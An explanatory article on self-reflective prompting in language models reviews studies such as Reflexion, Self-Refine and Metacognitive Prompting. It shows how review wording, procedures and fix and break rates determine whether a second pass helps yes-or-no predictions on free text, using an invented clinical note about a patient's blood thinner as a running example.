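# Self-reflective prompting and the robustness of language model predictions on free text

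## What self-reflective prompting is and what it is meant to improve

In self-reflective prompting, a large language model examines its own answer or reasoning, then keeps or revises the answer. A large language model is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and writes text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. The technique needs no retraining, only one or more extra prompts. Researchers also call it self-correction, self-refinement or reflection, though some also use these terms when the model gets outside help.

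Take an invented clinical note:

> Woman, 78, tripped on a rug at home this morning and hit her head. Atrial fibrillation. Took warfarin until March, when her cardiologist switched her to apixaban. Daughter reports that the apixaban ran out about two weeks ago and that her mother has not collected more. Alert, no weakness.

Warfarin and apixaban are blood thinners. The model must answer yes or no to whether the patient was taking a blood thinner when she fell. Its initial answer, called the first pass, is yes, because her cardiologist prescribed apixaban. The model is then prompted to check that answer against the note and keep or change it. In its review, the model writes that a prescription does not prove she was taking the drug, that her supply ran out two weeks before the fall, and that she has not collected more. Its answer after the review, called the second pass, is no.

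A review can also make a correct answer wrong. If the model had first answered no, the same prompt might have drawn its attention to "apixaban" and led it to switch to yes. The fix rate is the share of wrong first-pass answers that the review corrects, and the break rate is the share of correct ones that it makes wrong. The reflection gain measures the net effect as the second-pass score minus the first-pass score, in percentage points.

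The model's yes or no is a prediction, meaning a label, rating or answer that it chooses based on a given input. Marking a product review as positive, grading an essay from one to five and picking one of four exam options are all predictions, even though none of them concerns the future. Drafting an email is not a prediction. A prediction usually has a right answer that anyone can check it against. Several of the best-known successes of self-reflection come from drafts, which can improve in many ways at once.

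### Accuracy and robustness

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Robustness means keeping the same correct prediction across repeated runs, changes in wording and changes to irrelevant details of the input. Suppose a hospital puts the note through a model ten times, rewording the question in some runs and adding in others that the rug was blue. The model answers yes every time, but the correct answer is no, so it is neither accurate nor robust on this case. Another model might correctly answer no to the original note but change its answer to yes when the rug's colour is added, which makes it accurate on the original but not robust. A test that only counted how often answers change would rate the first model higher, even though it is always wrong.

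Instability of this kind is a familiar problem with language models. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, describe them as quite sensitive to small differences in prompt wording. In principle, a review could reduce this instability by correcting answers that depart from the reading the text supports, or increase it by adding another step at which two runs can diverge.

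### Input form and reasoning demand

Structured input is data in named fields, such as a table, a coded patient record or JSON (a text format that pairs each field name with a value). Free text is prose without fixed fields, such as a clinical note, a review or a chat message. Either kind of input can have low or high reasoning demand, which is the number of facts that a reader must find, combine or infer to reach the answer.

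| | Low reasoning demand | High reasoning demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured input** | Read one potassium value from a laboratory table and label it normal or high | Decide from dated fields for diagnoses, test results and prescriptions whether a drug could explain a patient's failing kidneys |
| **Free text** | Label the one-line review "Love this kettle" as positive or negative | Decide from the note about the fall whether the patient was taking a blood thinner |

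The note about the fall could also be written as a record, with fields for the drug, the date the pharmacy dispensed it, the number of days it would last and the date of the fall. The model would no longer have to find these facts in prose, but most of the reasoning would remain, because it would still have to add the days to the dispensing date and compare the result with the date of the fall. An experiment that compares easy tables with hard notes therefore cannot show whether a larger gain on the notes comes from the prose or from the difficulty.

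### Reasoning before the answer, feedback after it

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Plaat and colleagues trace the technique to work from 2022, when researchers found that step-by-step prompts helped with mathematical word problems. One well-known version adds "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. A review comes after the first answer. The two techniques combine easily, because the review can check the chain line by line and the model can write another chain of thought as part of the review.

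Reasoning models are trained to produce long reasoning, often with checks of their own, before they answer. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognition in LLMs* that these models often reflect without a special prompt, and that this reflection is associated with higher accuracy. They also cite work in which reasoning models reinforced their own errors through flawed reflection. A separate review prompt therefore adds a check to an answer that a reasoning model may already have checked several times, so a gain measured on an older model may not carry over.

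Reviews also differ in the information they use. In intrinsic reflection, the model uses only the input and its own output, as in the example of the fall. External feedback is information from outside the model about whether an answer is right, such as a test result, a tool's output or a label (the known correct answer). If a computer runs a test that the model wrote for its own program, the result is external feedback even though the model wrote the test, because the result comes from running the test and not from the model.

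### From metacognition to Reflexion and Self-Refine

The idea of a mind checking its own work comes from psychology, where it is called metacognition. *The case for metacognitive reflection*, a review for medical educators, gives the usual definition, "thinking about thinking", and traces an early one to the psychologist John Flavell, who included both knowledge and regulation of one's thinking. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) developed the idea into a two-level model. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a word, and the meta-level represents how that work is going. In monitoring, information about the object-level flows up to the meta-level. In control, information flows down, and the meta-level starts, continues, changes or stops the object-level's activity. Control yields no information by itself, so a system that can revise its work also needs a way to assess it.

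People are far from perfect at monitoring what they know. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, students could study each item for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall everything. Because they misjudged what they knew, they used this time badly and recalled only 49% of the items.

In self-reflective prompting, the first pass corresponds to the object level, judging whether the answer is right corresponds to monitoring, and keeping or changing it corresponds to control. The parallel is loose. Liu and colleagues note that papers on language models often use "metacognition" for any reflection followed by revision, which only partly matches its meaning in psychology. A prompt might still matter. According to Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, human confidence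 probably rests on a separate, second-order evaluation of one's own judgement, and language models may not form such an evaluation unless a prompt asks for it. They also note that both people and models tend towards overconfidence, which could make a model less reliable at reviewing its own answers.

Two papers from March 2023 turned the idea into working procedures. One of them, *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), has a model attempt a task repeatedly, with an evaluator scoring each attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short account of what went wrong, which is added to the prompt for the next attempt, usually with no more than two earlier accounts. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant passages in its prompt. On HumanEval, a set of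 short Python programming tasks, its score rose from 80% to 91%. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, an agent built on the older GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks.

All three successes relied on external feedback. For HotpotQA, a program reported whether each answer matched the reference answer. For HumanEval, the model wrote its own tests and a computer ran them. In ALFWorld, the agent saw how the game responded to each action, and in the best runs a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. The HotpotQA setup was the most favorable because the model retried only the questions it had got wrong, which made the break rate zero by design.

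The written reflections did contribute something of their own. On HotpotQA they added 8 points over a version that only carried the previous attempt forward. But they needed a signal to work from, as Shinn and colleagues showed by taking the loop apart on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust:

| Version of the loop (GPT-4, 2023) | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 60% |
| Tests, no written reflection | 60% |
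| Written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| Tests and written reflection | 68% |

They suggest that without tests, the model could not tell whether its program already worked and went on to make harmful edits. The drop from 60% to 52% amounts to only four problems, so it is weak evidence. The quality of the tests also mattered. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the full loop scored 77%, while a single attempt scored 80%. About 16% of the MBPP programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval.

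*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) works without an outside signal. A single model, using three prompts, writes a draft, criticises it, and rewrites it in response to the criticism. The prompts ask for criticism that names a specific phrase and a concrete change. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt, and the cycle runs for at most four rounds. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats this as a way of spending extra computation when answering, so that the model can "think twice (or more)".

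Madaan and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20 points across seven tasks and three OpenAI models. But six of the tasks involve writing or rewriting something, such as a reply in a conversation, an acronym or a faster program, and several of these were scored by how often a human judge or GPT-4 preferred the output. GPT-4's dialogue replies went from 25% to 75% on that measure. Only one task, a set of school mathematics problems, is a prediction in the sense used above, and its gain was zero for GPT-3.5 and 0.2 points for ChatGPT and GPT-4. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the solutions was that everything looked good, although about a quarter of the solutions were wrong. The 20-point average is therefore a poor guide to how a review affects a yes-or-no answer about a patient.

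In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues raised doubts about self-correction in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They separated intrinsic self-correction from correction with outside help and found that the models of the day could not correct their own reasoning unaided. They attributed Reflexion's gains in question answering, and the gains of RCI, another 2023 prompting method, to the correct-answer labels. They also argued that Self-Refine had benefited from a weak initial prompt on one task, since the feedback prompt contained instructions that the initial prompt should have included. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, sorted the early work in the same way, with Reflexion under answer labels and external tools and Self-Refine under intrinsic correction.

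### The hypothesis

The hypothesis to test is that the gain from reflection is largest on free text that requires a lot of reasoning. There are two fairly natural reasons to believe this.

One reason a second reading may help with free text is that long prose contains more details to overlook. A structured record has a separate field for the dispensing date, while a clinical note may mention an empty pill box only after a prescription that suggests the opposite conclusion. If the model relies on the prescription in its first answer, a second reading could catch the pill box. Madaan and colleagues explain one of their larger gains similarly. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on a task that required writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given keywords, and they reasoned that a model has more chances to miss a word on the first attempt when the list is long. But the model could check its sentence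 against that list. A clinical note comes with no list of the details that matter, so the model may overlook the same clause again when it reviews its answer.

The other reason is that hard questions leave more errors to fix. Suppose a review corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. If the model first gets 60 of 100 hard notes right, the review corrects 12 answers and spoils 6, raising the score to 66. If it first gets 90 of 100 easy notes right, the same review corrects 3 and spoils 9, lowering the score to 84. Self-Refine's mathematics task offers some support. When Madaan and colleagues let the model revise only the answers they knew to be wrong, GPT-3.5's score rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, while GPT-4, which had far fewer errors left, rose from 92.9% to 93.8%.

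The arithmetic assumes that the fix rate stays the same as questions get harder, but it may well fall, because whatever misled the model in the first pass is still there when it reviews its answer. Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer to begin with. The usual reply is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one, which Kamoi and colleagues identify as the assumption behind the simplest form of self-correction. If that assumption fails on hard free text, a review will fix few of the many errors there and may still change right answers to wrong ones.

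## How to write the review step

A review's fix rate and break rate depend on its design as well as on the model. Rewording one sentence of the instruction can double the number of right answers that the same model changes to wrong ones. The designer first chooses a procedure, which determines what the model sees and how many times it answers, and then writes the review prompt.

### Four procedures

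The cost of a procedure is easiest to count in calls. One call is one prompt sent to the model and one reply.

A single second pass takes two calls:

1. Send the model the text and the question, and store its answer.
2. Send the text, the question and the stored answer, with an instruction to review the answer and keep or change it. The answer in this reply is final.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) used this form in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* to compare models with people. Their second prompt added only the earlier answer, so any improvement had to come from the review. Some researchers split the second call in two, so the model first writes a critique and then revises its answer with the critique in its prompt. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) uses two calls for SAT questions and word games but three for harder open-ended problems, where a separate critique may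 expose specific gaps in the reasoning.

A loop that stops when the model declares itself satisfied takes at least two calls:

1. Get a first answer.
2. Ask the model to list what is wrong with the current answer, or to reply DONE if it finds nothing.
3. If the reply is DONE, return the current answer.
4. Otherwise send the answer and the criticism back and ask for a revision. Return to step 2, unless this was the fourth revision.

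Each revision adds a call for the rewrite and usually another for the next check, so this version needs at most nine calls. Its weak point is the stopping rule. ChatGPT approved most of its wrong mathematics solutions in the Self-Refine experiments, and a loop would have stopped immediately on those. A model that asks for revisions too often causes the opposite problem, because needless revisions can spoil right answers. If every round spoiled 5% of the right answers it received and corrected no wrong ones, four rounds would spoil about 19% of the answers that were right at the start.

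Critiquing several independent answers and then combining them takes 2*n* + 1 calls for *n* answers, or seven calls for three answers:

1. Ask the question *n* times in separate calls, with enough randomness in the model's sampling for the answers to differ.
2. Have the model critique each answer in a call of its own.
3. Send all the answers and critiques to a final call, which chooses or writes one answer.

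Disagreement among the answers shows where the model is inconsistent, which is information the final call can use and a single second pass lacks. The same seven calls could instead produce seven independent answers for a majority vote (self-consistency), so the critiques are worthwhile only if they work better than that vote.

A staged prompt needs only one call:

1. Write one prompt that tells the model to give a preliminary judgement, evaluate it, state a final answer and rate its confidence.
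2. Read the final answer from the reply and ignore the preliminary one.

All four procedures also need a rule for extracting the answer from the model's reply, and that rule can determine the result. In one run reported in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, solved the same 533 of 1,319 school mathematics problems before and after the review. The review required a verdict of KEEP or CHANGE. The model gave an explicit KEEP 869 times, and in another 432 cases the program kept the first answer by default. Because the default produced a third of the decisions, the lack of improvement is weak evidence about the model's judgement.

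Length limits can also distort the comparison. In another of Zhang's runs, the model Phi-4-reasoning-plus could use at most 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning. It hit that limit on 650 first passes and 546 reviews, so many of the measured changes were between two pieces of cut-off reasoning.

### Metacognitive Prompting

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, worked out the staged form in detail. One of their tasks, WiC, presents two sentences that share a word, and the model must decide whether the word means the same in both. The prompt gives the model five steps:

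1. Understand the word's context and meaning in each sentence.
2. Make a preliminary judgement.
3. Critically assess that judgement, and reconsider it if unsure.
4. Confirm the final answer and explain the reasoning.
5. Give a confidence from 0 to 100% and explain it.

The judgement at step 2 is the first pass and the answer at step 4 is the second. But the model makes the judgement with the instruction to criticise it already in the prompt, so the judgement may differ from the answer the model would give to a plain question. Wang and Zhao compared their prompt with other complete prompts. Their gains are therefore not reflection gains in the strict sense, because they combine the effect of the review with that of everything else in the five steps, including the careful reading at step 1.

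The tests used 600 examples from each of ten datasets and four models that newer ones have long since overtaken, namely Llama 2 (the 13-billion-parameter chat version), PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One rival prompt was "Let's think step by step". Another, plan-and-solve, told the model to understand the problem and devise a plan before carrying it out. The table gives averages over the four models, without worked examples in the prompt. The scores are accuracy for the first four tasks and MedNLI, and F1 for the others. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found.

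| Task | What the model decides | Step by step | Plan-and-solve | Metacognitive Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 85.9 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes or no, from a passage | 86.3 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| WiC | Whether a word keeps its meaning | 77.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 |
| BC5CDR-chem | Which words name chemicals | 95.0 | 95.6 | 96.4 |
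| DDI | How two drugs interact | 69.4 | 71.1 | 73.4 |
| MedNLI | Whether one clinical statement follows from another | 67.1 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| EUR-LEX | Which of 100 topics fit an EU law | 29.9 | 31.8 | 35.6 |
| LEDGAR | Which of 100 kinds of provision a contract clause is | 66.6 | 67.7 | 69.9 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | Which kinds of unfair term a clause contains | 48.8 | 51.0 | 55.8 |

Metacognitive Prompting scored highest on all ten datasets, beating step-by-step prompting by 1.4 to 7.0 points. Wang and Zhao report relative gains, which sound larger. Their highest, 26.9% on EUR-LEX, comes from Llama 2 rising from 25.6 to 32.5, or 6.9 points. When the prompts also contained five worked examples, the method beat a majority vote over ten sampled chains of thought by a relative 2.2 to 3.5% on average, with a tenth of the calls. However, PaLM 2 with this method tied with the vote on BoolQ and scored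 0.2 points below it on DDI and BC5CDR-chem.

The small differences may not be reliable, because Wang and Zhao report the best result from several runs, which hides how much the scores vary. GPT-4's improvement on BoolQ, from 90.4% to 91.4%, is a difference of about six answers out of 600.

The larger gains came in law and medicine, which fits the hypothesis that reviews help most on demanding free text. But those tasks also had the most room for improvement, and EUR-LEX is hard partly because the model must choose among 100 labels, which is different from combining facts. All ten datasets are text, so they offer no comparison with tables or records.

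Wang and Zhao also read through the method's errors and classed 68.3% as overthinking, mostly on simple tasks such as QQP and BoolQ, and 31.7% as overcorrection, in which the model moved away from a good initial reading during reassessment. One WiC item compares the use of "excite" for neurons with its use for a crowd watching fireworks. The model first answered, correctly, that the meanings differ. On re-evaluation it changed its answer, on the grounds that both involve triggering a reaction, and reported 90% confidence.

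That confidence figure was no fluke. Counting anything above 75% as high confidence, Wang and Zhao found these proportions over all models and datasets:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 55.6% | 5.1% |
| **Wrong** | 32.5% | 6.8% |

The results cast doubt on the paper's conclusion that the model's self-assessment is fairly reliable. High-confidence answers were right only 63% of the time, and 83% of the wrong answers came with high confidence. Someone who checked only the low-confidence answers by hand would have caught about one error in six.

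### Think² and the choice of tasks

In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) call it a "fundamental category error" to evaluate metacognition on standard language-understanding benchmarks, because those mostly test recall and basic comprehension. They argue that if a task doesn't elicit detailed reasoning, the model has nothing to monitor or correct.

The objection is persuasive for paraphrase detection, and the overthinking errors fit it well. It is weaker for MedNLI, which requires clinical inference. The replacement tasks are mainly mathematics and programming, so neither study tests much demanding free text, such as clinical notes.

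Elenjical and colleagues compared Metacognitive Prompting with their own staged prompt, named after the psychologist Ann Brown. With their prompt, the model restates the task and outlines an approach in the planning phase, watches for errors as it works in the monitoring phase, and checks the result in the evaluation phase. They ran both prompts on two small open models: Llama-3-8B, which has no special reasoning training, and Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. "Direct" is a plain request for the answer, and "CoT" is chain of thought. All scores are percentages.

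| Llama-3-8B | Direct | CoT | Metacognitive | Ann Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.71 | 77.98 | 74.26 | 69.55 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 5.25 | 25.62 | 3.38 | 5.12 |
| MBPP (writing short programs) | 64.64 | 69.79 | 67.92 | 66.51 |
| TruthfulQA (resisting common misconceptions) | 49.57 | 49.82 | 49.20 | 51.16 |
| CorrectBench (finding and correcting errors) | 52.91 | 75.02 | 74.86 | 68.14 |
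| AIME (competition mathematics) | 1.29 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.29 |

The same prompts gave these scores on the reasoning model:

| Qwen3-8B | Direct | CoT | Metacognitive | Ann Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.72 | 90.89 | 88.38 | 91.65 |
| CRUXEval-O | 55.50 | 55.75 | 56.50 | 55.88 |
| MBPP | 74.94 | 85.25 | 73.07 | 79.39 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.94 | 50.06 | 53.00 | 50.67 |
| CorrectBench | 79.03 | 82.15 | 82.56 | 82.56 |
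| AIME | 4.82 | 4.93 | 5.57 | 5.89 |

Llama-3-8B's score on GSM8K fell from 80.71% with the direct prompt to 69.55% with the Ann Brown prompt. Elenjical and colleagues suggest that the small model lost track of the math while trying to follow the prompt's rigid phases. They did not test that explanation separately, but it is consistent with the pattern across prompts, where the model's score fell a few more points with each added layer of structure. Qwen3-8B's score barely fell with the Ann Brown prompt on the same problems.

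On CorrectBench, the Ann Brown prompt raised Llama-3-8B's score by 15 points over the direct prompt, but ordinary chain of thought raised it by 22. The comparison with chain of thought matters more because it suggests that the benefit came from room to reason and that the prompt's phases reduced it. Qwen3-8B's AIME scores are hard to interpret because Elenjical and colleagues capped every reply at 2,048 tokens, which is very little for a reasoning model working on a competition problem.

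Readers also compared Qwen3-8B's reasoning under different prompts, over 580 pairs, and found the Ann Brown version more trustworthy in 84.1% of comparisons, excluding ties. The paper's headline claim of a threefold increase in successful self-correction also comes from this exercise and rests on 12 recoveries from 24 errors, compared with 7 from 43. Because the accuracy scores are so close, the preference mostly shows that staged reasoning reads well, and a designer who judges a review prompt by how its output reads will probably overrate it.

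To reduce the overhead, Elenjical and colleagues added a short call in which the same model labels each question FAST or SLOW, and only questions labeled SLOW get the staged prompt. This raised Qwen3-8B's CRUXEval-O score by two points. But Llama-3-8B's CorrectBench score dropped from 68.14% to 57.34%, apparently because the model treated short questions as easy.

### How wording biases the result

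In *Self-Reflection Outcome is Sensitive to Prompt Construction*, Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024) collected review prompts from earlier papers and noticed that most tell the model to look for mistakes. They took four of these and wrote a milder version of each. They then tested all eight with Llama-3 8B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The model scored 64.4% before any review.

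| Review prompt | Accuracy after review | Break rate |
|---|---|---|
| "What's the problem with the response below?" | 57.8% | 18.9% |
| "Verify that the response below is correct" | 63.5% | 7.6% |
| Is the previous response wrong or not? If so, what is wrong? | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Is the previous response correct or not? If so, what is correct? | 53.6% | 29.8% |
| "Please review and critique your previous response" | 55.6% | 23.4% |
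| "Please review and appraise your previous response" | 57.5% | 21.3% |
| Examine the response to identify any errors | 53.2% | 32.5% |
| Examine the response | 54.3% | 27.3% |

The milder prompt in each pair did better, but all eight prompts left the model less accurate than no review. In the top pair, "What's the problem" made the model change about 122 of its 644 correct answers to wrong ones, compared with about 49 for "Verify". Judging by the accuracy figures, "What's the problem" led it to correct about 56 of the 356 wrong answers, and "Verify" about 40. The more aggressive wording therefore fixed about 16 more answers than the milder one but spoiled about 73 more.

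Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues then tried deliberately conservative prompts. In a second run on MMLU, they told the model to check whether its answer was wrong, to verify whether it was correct, or to check whether it was "wrong or correct". They also took a vote over reviews from the first two prompts and kept the original answer when the vote was tied.

| Review (Llama-3 8B, MMLU) | Accuracy | Break rate | Wrong answers left wrong |
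|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | – | – |
| Check whether wrong | 59.9% | 17.0% | 62.7% |
| Verify whether correct | 65.0% | 0.3% | 96.0% |
| Check whether wrong or correct | 65.2% | 1.2% | 91.7% |
| Vote over the first two prompts | 65.1% | 0.9% | 94.9% |

Conservative wording nearly eliminated needless changes, but mainly because the model rarely changed any answer. On GSM8K, the error-hunting prompt lowered accuracy from 82.5% to 64.3%, while the verifying prompt left it at 82.6%. Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues conclude that the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If so, the wording only affects how readily the model changes its answers.

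A later version of the paper extended the test to three small models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. One dataset was MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models gave their first answers in response to either a simple prompt or one that required a chain of thought. Each accuracy figure is an average of three runs.

| Review prompt | Simple first pass: Gemini | GPT | Llama | Chain-of-thought first pass: Gemini | GPT | Llama |
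|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 55.6% | 62.1% | 36.1% | 60.1% | 65.5% | 39.1% |
| Is it correct? (one word) | 51.2% | 55.1% | 30.9% | 58.4% | 65.7% | 34.0% |
| Is it wrong? (one word) | 45.8% | 52.5% | 29.8% | 58.0% | 65.5% | 33.5% |
| Correct or wrong? (one word) | 49.4% | 59.2% | 29.2% | 58.3% | 65.6% | 33.8% |
| Change or keep, with a brief explanation | 52.1% | 59.8% | 30.7% | 59.7% | 65.0% | 34.8% |
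| Evaluate critically, revise if needed | 43.4% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 57.8% | 65.1% | 37.1% |

Of the 30 scores after review, 26 are lower than the score without review, and the largest improvement is 1.6 points. Writing out a chain of thought in the first pass, without any review, raised every model's score by 3.0 to 4.5 points. It also prevented most of the harm from review for GPT-4o-mini, whose scores vary by 11 points after a simple first pass and by less than one point after a chain of thought. Llama's scores fell after review with either kind of first pass.

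No wording was best for every model. Critical evaluation gave GPT-4o-mini its only clear gain but was the worst choice for Gemini. Gemini's results are noisy, though. Its 43.4% score has a standard deviation of 9.3 points over three runs. When the researchers turned off random sampling, four of the five reviews improved Gemini's chain-of-thought answers by 1.1 to 1.7 points.

The prompts differ in format as well as wording, which makes them harder to compare. Three of them require a one-word verdict followed by the final answer, with no room for reasoning. On GSM8K the format may have mattered more than the question. Gemini scored 93.1% with a chain of thought, 92.5% after the critical evaluation and 2.5% after a prompt to assign probabilities to being right and wrong. The number it was supposed to repeat probably got lost among the probabilities, since the model is unlikely to have changed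 its answer to nearly every problem. The change-or-keep prompt carries a similar risk because it numbers its options 1 and 2, so a reply of "2" to a mathematics problem could be either a choice or an answer.

Newer evidence on wording supports the same conclusion. Zhang tested five review instructions on BoolQ with 11 open models, keeping each model's first answers the same across instructions. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. The more forcefully an instruction pushed the model to switch, the more often the review introduced errors than corrected them.

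### Short cues

A review prompt can be as short as one word. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before revising, and several researchers have tried adding such words by hand. In *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lee and Wu (2025) gave two small models GSM8K problems with a flawed chain of thought, appended a single cue, and let the models continue.

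| Cue | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 36.0% | 58.7% |
| Alternatively | 47.0% | 68.4% |
| Check | 36.3% | 53.7% |
| End-of-text marker | 32.8% | 25.2% |
| # | 28.1% | 32.7% |
| % | 27.8% | 42.8% |
| Answer | 3.7% | 15.7% |
| Result | 7.1% | 20.6% |
| Output | 4.6% | 7.9% |

Words such as "Answer" made the models state the flawed conclusion immediately. The reflective words did best. Chang and colleagues infer that explicit cues make reasoning more reliable.

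Their search for further cues makes it less clear that the benefit comes from reflection. They looked for words that produced internal activity similar to that following "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Check", then tested the closest matches. "Oops" reached 70.3% on Gemma, which fits the idea of reflection. But "Then" reached 46.2% on Qwen, well above "Wait", and "Furthermore" equalled "Wait" on Gemma, though neither word suggests that anything is wrong. Much of the benefit may come from getting the model to keep writing. The scoring could also exaggerate the benefit, because a reply counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it, and longer replies contain more numbers.

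The experiment also cannot measure a break rate, because every chain of thought contained a planted error from another source. A cue that made the model treat all reasoning as suspect would have scored very well. In ordinary use, where most first answers are right, the same cue could lead the model to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

### One note, three review prompts

The note about the woman who tripped on a rug makes these differences concrete. The question is whether she was taking a blood thinner when she fell. The right answer is no, because her apixaban had run out two weeks earlier. Suppose the model sees the note, the question and its first answer, followed by one of three instructions. The first is a leading prompt:

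> Find the mistake in this answer and correct it.

This wording presupposes a mistake, so on a yes-or-no question the model can comply only by switching its answer. If a model's first answers were 80% accurate, always complying would reduce its accuracy to 20%. A model that first answered yes would switch to the correct answer, no, whether or not it noticed the empty supply. A model that first answered no would have to find a reason to say yes, and the cardiologist's switch to apixaban is a good one. A bare "Are you sure?" also pushes the model to switch, but less strongly.

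An agree-or-disagree prompt leaves both outcomes open:

> Do you agree or disagree with this answer? Explain briefly, then answer yes or no.

Here the model can keep its answer and still follow the instruction, but the prompt sets no standard for changing it. The model might keep a wrong yes by repeating that the cardiologist prescribed the drug. It might also abandon a correct no because, after a head injury, it is safer to assume the patient is on a blood thinner, which may be sensible medicine but does not answer the question.

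A neutral prompt can set such a standard:

> Compare this answer with the note. If specific words in the note show that the answer is wrong, quote them exactly, explain the error in one sentence and give the new answer. Otherwise, repeat the answer.

If the model's first answer is yes, it can quote "the apixaban ran out about two weeks ago" and change to no. If its first answer is no, the quotation that most seems to support a change is "her cardiologist switched her to apixaban", but the model must then explain why a prescription in March proves that she was taking the drug on the day of the fall. Because the instruction requires a quotation, a program can also reject any change whose quotation does not appear in the note, although it cannot judge whether a real quotation justifies the change.

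The quotation rule goes further than the prompts that Liu, AlDahoul and colleagues tested, and it probably shares the weakness of their conservative prompts, which left more than 90% of the errors in place. It is especially ill-suited to errors about what a text leaves out. If the note hadn't mentioned the supply running out and the right answer were "not stated", no words in it would contradict a "yes". To handle such cases, the prompt could let the model quote the words its first answer relied on and identify what they don't establish. For example, "Switched her to apixaban" establishes that she had a prescription, but not whether she was still taking the tablets.

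## How to measure whether the review helps

Measuring a review takes a set of inputs with known answers and a log of the model's answer to each one before and after the review. Every item then falls into one of four groups:

| | Right after the review | Wrong after the review |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Stays right | Broken |
| **Wrong before** | Fixed | Stays wrong |

Write *a* for first-pass accuracy, *f* for the fix rate and *b* for the break rate. Of the share *a* of answers that are right at first, a fraction 1 − *b* stay right. Of the remaining 1 − *a*, a fraction *f* turn right. The second-pass accuracy *a′* is therefore

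*a′* = *a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

and the reflection gain is (1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, derive the same equation, with the name "confidence level" for 1 − *b* and "critique score" for *f*. As Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out, the equation is bookkeeping and not a theory of how models behave. It holds exactly on any set of items, provided the tester scores both answers by the same rule.

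Here is the equation at work on 1,000 items, with a fix rate of 20% and a break rate of 5% throughout:

| First-pass accuracy | Fixed | Broken | Second-pass accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 of 500 | 25 of 500 | 57.5% |
| 80% | 40 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80.0% |
| 90% | 20 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 87.5% |

### Break-even and repeated review

A review raises accuracy when (1 − *a*)*f* is larger than *ab*, or equivalently, when *f*/*b* is larger than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 50% accuracy, the fix rate only has to exceed the break rate. At 80% it has to be more than 4 times as high, and at 95% more than 19 times. At 95% accuracy, a review with a break rate above about 5.3% therefore lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error.

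Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, applied this rule to seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of yes-or-no questions. Repeated review was harmless only for models with a break rate below 0.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points of accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. A prompt that made GPT-4o-mini verify its answer first cut its break rate from 2% to zero, which turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. The prompt did not make the model better at finding its errors.

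If the two rates stay constant, repeating the review moves accuracy towards a fixed point. Setting *a′* equal to *a* in the equation gives

*a*\* = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

which is 20/25, or 80%, in the example. Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − *f* − *b*, here 0.75. A predictor that starts at 50% goes to 57.5%, 63.1% and 67.3% over three rounds. One that starts at 90% goes to 87.5%, 85.6% and 84.2%. So the same review raises a weak predictor and lowers a strong one.

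In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared this prediction with five rounds of actual review on eight models and found a close fit. They also gave Llama-3 8B starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time. This fixed point is an upper bound, as they call it, only for a predictor that starts below it.

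### Why hard tasks can show larger gains

When the fix and break rates are constant, a review helps more where the first pass is weaker. In the earlier example, it helped more on hard notes than on easy ones, although the model reviewed both equally well. A larger gain on demanding free text therefore doesn't show that the model reviews such text better. To show that, an experiment would have to find a higher fix rate or a lower break rate on that text.

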